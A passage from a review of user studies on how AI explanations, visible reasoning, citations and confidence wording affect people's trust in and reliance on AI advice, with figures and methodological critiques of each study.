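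People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. They rated a randomly picked right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly picked wrong one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time.

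In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave no reasons and stated only the model's confidence level. People were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent on this with long explanations and 57 percent with only the confidence statement.

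These estimates are beliefs about accuracy, not ratings of trust. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. Their accuracy was therefore close to the model's. They scored 51 percent with GPT-3.5, which scored 52 percent, and 45 percent with PaLM2, which scored 47 percent. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

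People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure." When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers more clearly, but people's own answers were no more accurate.

Newer models would get many more of these questions right, so the same high confidence would be more accurate. People would probably still struggle to spot the remaining errors, unless the wording of the answers reflected the models' uncertainty.

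### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how seeing this reasoning affects people's decisions. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

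Participants first studied ten past hiring decisions. They then judged 40 new candidates. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. Every correct answer earned them 7.5 cents. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same information: ratings of the candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the correct answers. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

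One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw brief reasoning, a single line of argument that led to the recommendation. The third saw extensive reasoning, which added two more for the same recommendation. The text appeared word by word so that people would read it.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
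| Agreement when participants knew more than the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Reasoning raised agreement with the AI in both halves, although the increase from brief reasoning in the first half narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second half, when people had good reason to overrule the AI more often, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

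Brief and extensive reasoning did not differ detectably in either half. In the second half, the first line of argument raised agreement by 4 points, and the two extra lines raised it by only another 0.4. But the extra lines only argued for the same conclusion in other ways, and a longer text with new facts about the candidate might have had more effect.

The result seems to conflict with the finding that longer explanations make people more confident. One possible reason is that participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues each saw explanations of different lengths and could compare them, while each hiring manager saw only one amount of reasoning. People can also become more confident in an answer they would have accepted anyway, which raises their probability estimates but not the number of answers they agree with.

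Chen, Gao and Liang call agreement "trust," but in Lee and See's terms it is reliance. Chen and colleagues asked about trust in AI only to check that the groups were comparable. The personality rating made everyone more accurate, but the gain was smaller for people who saw reasoning. The researchers conclude that visible reasoning leads people to make less use of what they know. Part of the difference, however, arises because people who saw reasoning started from a higher score. They did slightly better than the others in the first half, when following the AI was sensible.

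A stronger model would not solve this problem, because it would still lack the personality rating. A model that asked users what else they knew might solve it.

The hiring managers saw an edited version of Gemini's reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that makes it available. They gave 125 high school graduates exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of R1's answers were right. People who saw only the answer accepted 61 percent of the right answers and about 53 percent of the wrong ones. With the raw reasoning, the figures were 76 and about 55 percent, and with a summary of the reasoning, they were 65 and 52 percent.

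The figures reported by Palod and colleagues do not quite support their conclusion that raw reasoning persuades people without informing them. People judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly with the reasoning and 53.8 percent without it. They did equally well with an explanation that argued both for and against the answer, but they accepted fewer right answers (68 percent) and fewer wrong ones (about 47 percent) than with the reasoning.

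Each group had only 25 people, too few to detect an effect as small as the one on the hiring managers. The small sample size matters most for the summary, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of raw reasoning. Newer models would also solve more of these problems, so people who accepted every answer would rarely be wrong.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice faulty reasoning. Each of 800 people read a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, with reasoning from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The researchers left some of this reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail.

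| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust (1–7) | Agreement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 3.23 | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 | 3.38 |

People noticed invented details much more often than missing ones, and they trusted the system about one point less when its reasoning contained an invented detail. Untrue details can therefore reduce trust in a system if readers can compare them with a picture. However, the researchers asked about errors before asking about trust, which may have made readers more critical than usual.

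A confident tone made readers less likely to report errors but did not change their trust or agreement. Because the questions were moral ones, the experiment is weaker evidence about the accuracy of people's decisions. Park and colleagues also examined the reasoning of six models and found that missing steps were the most common fault. If newer models' reasoning contains fewer contradictions and invented details, the remaining errors may be mostly ones that readers overlook.

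### Relevant and random citations

Citations are concrete details that users can, in principle, check. In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links from a web search for the answer, while others saw links that belonged to other participants' questions.

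Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so here too, having any citations mattered more than the number. Even the gain from five citations over none was less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Ding and colleagues report that random citations also increased trust, but their evidence is weak. In their statistical model, relevant citations add 0.39 points to trust ratings, while random ones add only about 0.13, an effect that could easily be due to chance. They also analyzed the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are. When people looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations.

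*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) provides stronger evidence that bad citations can increase trust. In a large experiment, links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search results, even when they were incorrect or invented.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants only rated their trust and made no decisions that could be right or wrong. The researchers ran the web search for citations after ChatGPT had answered, so the citations played no part in how it produced the answers. Citations from a newer chatbot that searches first and writes from what it finds can be better evidence, and any extra trust in its answers may be deserved.

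### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues measured how people use explanations and links. In their main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw answers from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanatory paragraph from ChatGPT, some with three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, some with both and some with neither. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

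The last column of the table is the average accuracy over right and wrong advice.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, so links alone led to the most correct decisions. When answers had neither explanations nor links, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the questions were misleading. This probably would not happen with ordinary questions.

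The researchers recorded people's confidence in their own final answers, which is related to trust but not the same. When Theta was wrong, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 with a bare answer, 5.47 with an explanation and 5.43 with links. The links raised confidence even though they made people less likely to follow bad advice.

The best display would change if a newer model were right more often. If Theta were right nine times out of ten and people responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, about 74 percent of their decisions would be correct with an explanation and links, 72 percent with an explanation alone, 69 percent with links alone and 63 percent with a bare answer. An explanation with links works better than links alone once the chatbot is right more than about 57 percent of the time.

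Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could reveal the error. In the wrong answer about Brazil, ChatGPT put the country's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. People agreed with these answers 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent. The specific figures helped because readers could do the arithmetic. With only three such explanations, some of the difference may come from the questions. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often, and readers couldn't detect a wrong answer this way if its explanation was consistent.

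### Evidence beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate eight claims, including that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, judged each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

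One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. The explanations had no significant effect on rated trust or on how often people used the AI's verdict. People used correct verdicts 73 percent of the time and wrong ones 36 percent of the time. They made good decisions about 69 percent of the time, if that means either using a correct verdict or choosing to do more research when the verdict was wrong, though more research would not necessarily have led them to the right answer.

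Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully with or without an explanation. This is plausible, since participants said they used the evidence more than anything else on the screen. But everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the results cannot show how people would have done without it. The model's mistakes may also have been easy to spot because participants had only two short documents to check. A stronger model would probably make subtler mistakes, and longer documents would take more time to check.

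Participants used explanations partly in place of the evidence. Of those who had no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had one. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less.

Concrete details can make a document more convincing to some readers even when they don't know where the details came from. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants' comments showed that some people then judged a document's credibility by its format and language, and most often by whether it contained statistics.

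Linking claims more closely to evidence can also reduce trust. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers, with and without an interface that matched claims in the model's answers to evidence. The interface lowered their trust in the model by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but did not significantly change how much they relied on it or how confident they felt.

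### What people check in ordinary use

A citation can expose an error only if someone looks at it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined how people use the AI summaries at the top of many Google results pages. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often people looked at the references in several chatbots' answers. The table compares their results with those of the experiments.

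| Source | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Clicking a source cited in the summary | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |
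| Kim and colleagues | Clicking at least one link | 26% of answers with links |
| Warren and colleagues | Opening both documents for every claim | 64% of participants |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing, but the range is so wide that the setting must matter. The fact-checkers could open a document without leaving the page, and their task was to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use. Most people who search Google have no such task. The chatbot users seldom checked the answers but were highly satisfied with them, including those from systems with less accurate references.

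Checking sources helped participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but those who checked still usually answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong. In those cases, people who clicked a link got the answer right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who saw links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from how careful they were.

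Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 real exchanges in which a person replied to a chatbot's answer. The exchanges came from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, dating from 2023 to 2025, and another language model classified the replies. In about 369,000 exchanges, the person was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. People asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of these, and continued without doing either in the rest.

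Such questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, people questioned more than 70 percent of the answers. These conversations were more often about technical help or information than about writing.

About 32 percent of the answers invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address. A phrase such as "according to orthopedic research" sounds specific but gives the user no source to open. Biswas and Lin estimate that their program for finding such phrases was right only about two thirds of the time. After they allowed for these errors, the phrases were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. Some links that the original users could see may also be missing from the collections.

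Users were somewhat more likely both to ask for support and to object after an answer that invoked an authority, so these phrases did not seem to stop people from asking questions. The pattern for visible reasoning was less clear. It was associated more with objections in one collection and more with requests for support in the other. Because the answers were not assigned at random, these associations cannot show that the phrases or the reasoning caused the replies.

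The conversations also contain no trust ratings, and Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right. A doctor who silently checks a chatbot's answer in a textbook and then asks the next question counts as having accepted it. Newer chatbots that add links by default would narrow the gap between claimed and visible sources, but the Google results suggest few people would click the links.

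## When details help users catch an aid's mistakes

How often people check an AI's sources probably depends partly on how much effort checking takes. Differences in that effort may also explain why some details help people catch an aid's mistakes, while others only make its advice more persuasive.

### Explanations that allow checking

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the whole review,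 which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

On this view, an explanation of a single answer does not have to show how the AI reached it. The highlighted sentence confirms Einstein's birthplace even if the AI never used that sentence. The exact numerical weights of a large model would faithfully describe how it works, but nobody could use them to check one answer.

Explanations that list the most important factors sometimes expose a blunder, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom improves decisions, because an AI often gives a credible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. The AI may also give a right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason still has to solve the case from scratch.

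Fok and Weld compare this theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. They classified the explanations in five cases as allowing people to check the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld could already see the studies' results when they classified the explanations.

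If people can check an AI's answers, even a poor AI can help them. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly works with an AI that is right 10 percent of the time. The person can always recognize the AI's right answers, so they accept those and classify the other 90 percent of images alone. Together they get 82 percent right (10 + 0.8 × 90).

### How a useful detail saves time

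In a made-up example, the wrist aid reports a fracture in 100 X-rays and is wrong about ten of them. A doctor needs 60 seconds to examine a whole X-ray and always reaches the right answer. The hospital can show only the verdict, add a paragraph about how the aid works, or mark the suspected break on the image. The paragraph takes 15 seconds to read and does not shorten the examination. With the mark, the doctor needs ten seconds to see whether the bone is broken at that spot, and examines the whole X-ray only if it is not.

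| Shown on the screen | Time to check all 100 | Mistakes caught in 40 minutes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 100 minutes | 4 of 10 |
| Verdict and paragraph | 125 minutes | about 3 of 10 |
| Verdict and marked break | about 27 minutes | 10 of 10 |

The paragraph adds detail but leaves a busy doctor worse off than the verdict alone. The mark helps only if the doctor can recognize a break on sight. Otherwise, it could mislead the doctor, as Warden and colleagues' arrow misled many of their students.

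The mark also helps only when the aid reports a break. If the aid reports that a bone is intact, it has no spot to mark, and the doctor has to examine the whole X-ray. Fok and Weld describe the same limit with mazes. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that runs through a wall does not prove that there is none. They also suggest that some questions require details about the alternatives. For example, someone checking which of three exits is closest needs the shortest routes to all three, not just the route to one.

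### Deciding whether to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort in this way. In their account, a person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or work harder by solving the problem alone or checking the AI's explanation. The choice depends on the effort required and the reward for being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if checking it is much easier than solving the problem. They suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation was about as much work as doing the task.

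They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting made no detectable difference to overreliance in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, but reduced it in 50-by-50 mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the effect in what appear to be log odds. If they are, highlighting cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by more than four fifths.

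The second experiment gave people the same route as a written list of turns beside the maze. People accepted wrong answers more often with the list than with the highlighted route, and about as often as with no explanation. The list specified every step, so it was as detailed as the highlighting, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In a small third experiment, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

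In the fourth experiment, 114 people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Yin and colleagues' bonus of 10 cents made no significant difference, perhaps because people cannot check a prediction about a speed date however hard they try. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

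These explanations were ideal because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A real aid might mark a harmless shadow that looks just like a fracture. The mazes were also low-stakes, and some participants enjoyed them. The researchers tried to keep trust constant by not telling people how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback during the main task. Their results therefore show that a detail can reduce overreliance, but not that it does so by making trust more accurate.

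### Making people think first

Even an explanation that is easy to check may not help people who decide quickly and ignore it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick decisions so that people think a case through. Their 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor.

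A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75 percent of the time. In the simple designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
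|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who got wrong advice still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also relied less on good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 72 percent with the simple ones.

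The explanations listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized, and its mistakes came from overlooking the one with the most carbohydrates. If it missed rice, for example, anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed. Yet with the simple designs, people followed the wrong suggestion 64 percent of the time, so making an error easy to find is not enough if people don't look for it.

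People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), though neither difference was significant. Participants who trusted or liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that picks the design its users rate highest may therefore pick one that leads them to make more mistakes.

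Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, their success at giving complete answers, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, rose from 2 to 11 percent, compared with a rise from 3 to 6 percent for the others. But both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient. The main comparison pooled the three forcing designs, so it provides little evidence about deciding first by itself. In Spillner and colleagues' later experiment, deciding first made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

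### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Another remedy is to withhold advice in cases where people do better without it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, base this on a simple difference:

value of showing the advice = chance of error without it − chance of error with it

Suppose people misjudge one kind of email 30 percent of the time alone and 20 percent of the time with advice. The value of the advice is 10 percentage points, so the system should show it. If they misjudge another kind 10 percent of the time alone and 15 percent with advice, the value is −5 points and the system should withhold it. If the system can show advice in only a limited number of cases, it should choose those with the highest value. A person who has judged an email alone can't judge it afresh with advice, so the researchers estimated the two error rates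 from different people.

They first applied the rule to existing records of people's decisions. When judging possibly fraudulent emails, people were right about 79 percent of the time without advice and 76 percent with it. Accuracy was about 81 percent when the rule showed advice in at most 30 percent of cases. For blurry photographs, people were right 77 percent of the time alone and 85 percent with advice. The rule raised accuracy to about 86 percent, but only when it could show advice in up to 90 percent of cases. Choosing when to show advice therefore adds little if the advice is nearly always useful.

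Giacchetta and colleagues then had 545 new people judge 20 emails or photographs each. For some, the rule determined when the advice appeared, while others requested it themselves. With photographs, accuracy was 80 percent under the rule and 77 percent when people chose, a significant difference. With emails, accuracy was 82 percent under the rule and 83 percent when people chose. The researchers did not include groups that always or never saw advice, so the results only compare the rule with people's own choices.

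People followed the advice about emails 85 percent of the time when the rule supplied it and 96 percent of the time when they had asked for it. People given advice by the rule would have been 85 percent accurate if they had always followed it. The researchers suggest that people value advice less when they did not ask for it. But people probably ask for advice when they are unsure, and unsure people are more likely to follow advice anyway.

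### Trusting AI teammates in a quiz

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced quiz players who had to decide whether to let an AI answer for them and whether to accept its suggestions. In 24 quiz games, 23 people formed teams with 16 AI agents that other participants had built. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer without permission, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute the AI to stop it from answering.

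Teams decided whether to mute the AI based mainly on its recent accuracy. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and teams gained 79 percent of the points they would have gained with perfect foresight. But they made 73 percent of the decisions later than they should have, often after the AI had given wrong answers. This delay resembles the inertia of trust in Lee and Moray's experiments.

In the other part, the team agreed on an answer and then saw two AI suggestions, each with a confidence figure and an explanation. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI, with 93 percent confidence, reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon. The other, with 87 percent confidence, correctly answered nitrogen, which is element 7, midway between boron at 5 and fluorine at 9. The team could check this in seconds, whereas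 the confidence figures favored the wrong answer. When people and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right hardly better than chance.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. This is some of the best evidence that concrete details can improve decisions, since players could compare the cited clues with the question. But players trusted explanations with features such as quotations and wording similar to the question, while different features, such as coherent reasoning, predicted a right answer. The agents also wrote their own explanations, so the explanations that cited clues may have been better in other ways.

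Gor and colleagues found that teams missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9 percent of cases, and a wrong one misled them in 1.7 percent. The AI agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were between 30 and 80 percent accurate. With the much stronger models of late 2026, teams would have fewer wrong suggestions to resist and more to lose by rejecting good ones.

### The pooled evidence

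*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis of people working with AI. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

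Results varied enormously around these averages. When the combination was compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, about 98 percent of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments, not chance. Much depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. If people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but if the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

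Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People who know a subject well may also be better at recognizing when the AI is wrong. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where people's corrections introduce more errors than they fix.

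Explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reached a similar conclusion from 27 articles on classification tasks. In a comparison of 7,706 participants, adding explanations to an AI's advice improved performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Explanations that listed important factors, gave examples or described what would change the answer did not differ significantly in their effect.

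Research on doctors who use language models supports the same conclusion. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that doctors with AI did not always do better than AI alone. Medical documentation improved in quality, but factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36 percent. They recommend interfaces that show uncertainty and help doctors verify what the model writes.

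All these meta-analyses pool results on performance, not trust. They also average over explanations that people could check and ones they could not. If Fok and Weld are right, the average effect should be small, because most of the explanations researchers have tested do not allow checking.

### Can explanations calibrate trust?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should stop trying to calibrate users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact. Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model or from estimates of how much each factor mattered. A simpler model that matched the original perfectly could replace it, but one that doesn't match may misrepresent what the original does, and users cannot tell when. The argument does not apply to models simple enough to understand directly.

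Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Doctors could learn from such tests how far to trust the wrist aid in general, and on blurred images if the experts tested those separately. They could not learn whether the aid is wrong about the X-ray on the screen. A marked break can help a doctor judge that, even if the mark is not reliable evidence of how the aid works. The objection is therefore strong against explanations presented as revealing a model's reasoning, but weaker against details that let people check its answer.

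The best result for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, a 2024 study of experts doing real tasks from their own fields. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap, which colors the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps. Heatmaps may have helped so much because experts who know what a fault looks like can examine the colored area and judge for themselves.

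Explanations did not improve accuracy in another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants got 37.0 percent of answers right alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also reading its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. But they knew the AI had been about 76 percent accurate in the past, and they would have done much better by always following it.

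Such failures may occur partly because people rarely find out whether an explanation led them to the right answer. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When participants received explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 percent credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When participants received both, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

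Feedback could calibrate trust in a way that explanations alone cannot, because users would learn which kinds of explanation tend to come with mistakes. But none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Ahn and colleagues varied both feedback and explanations and found little gain in accuracy, but their charts gave people no way to check a prediction about a speed date. Feedback combined with explanations that people can check still needs a direct test.
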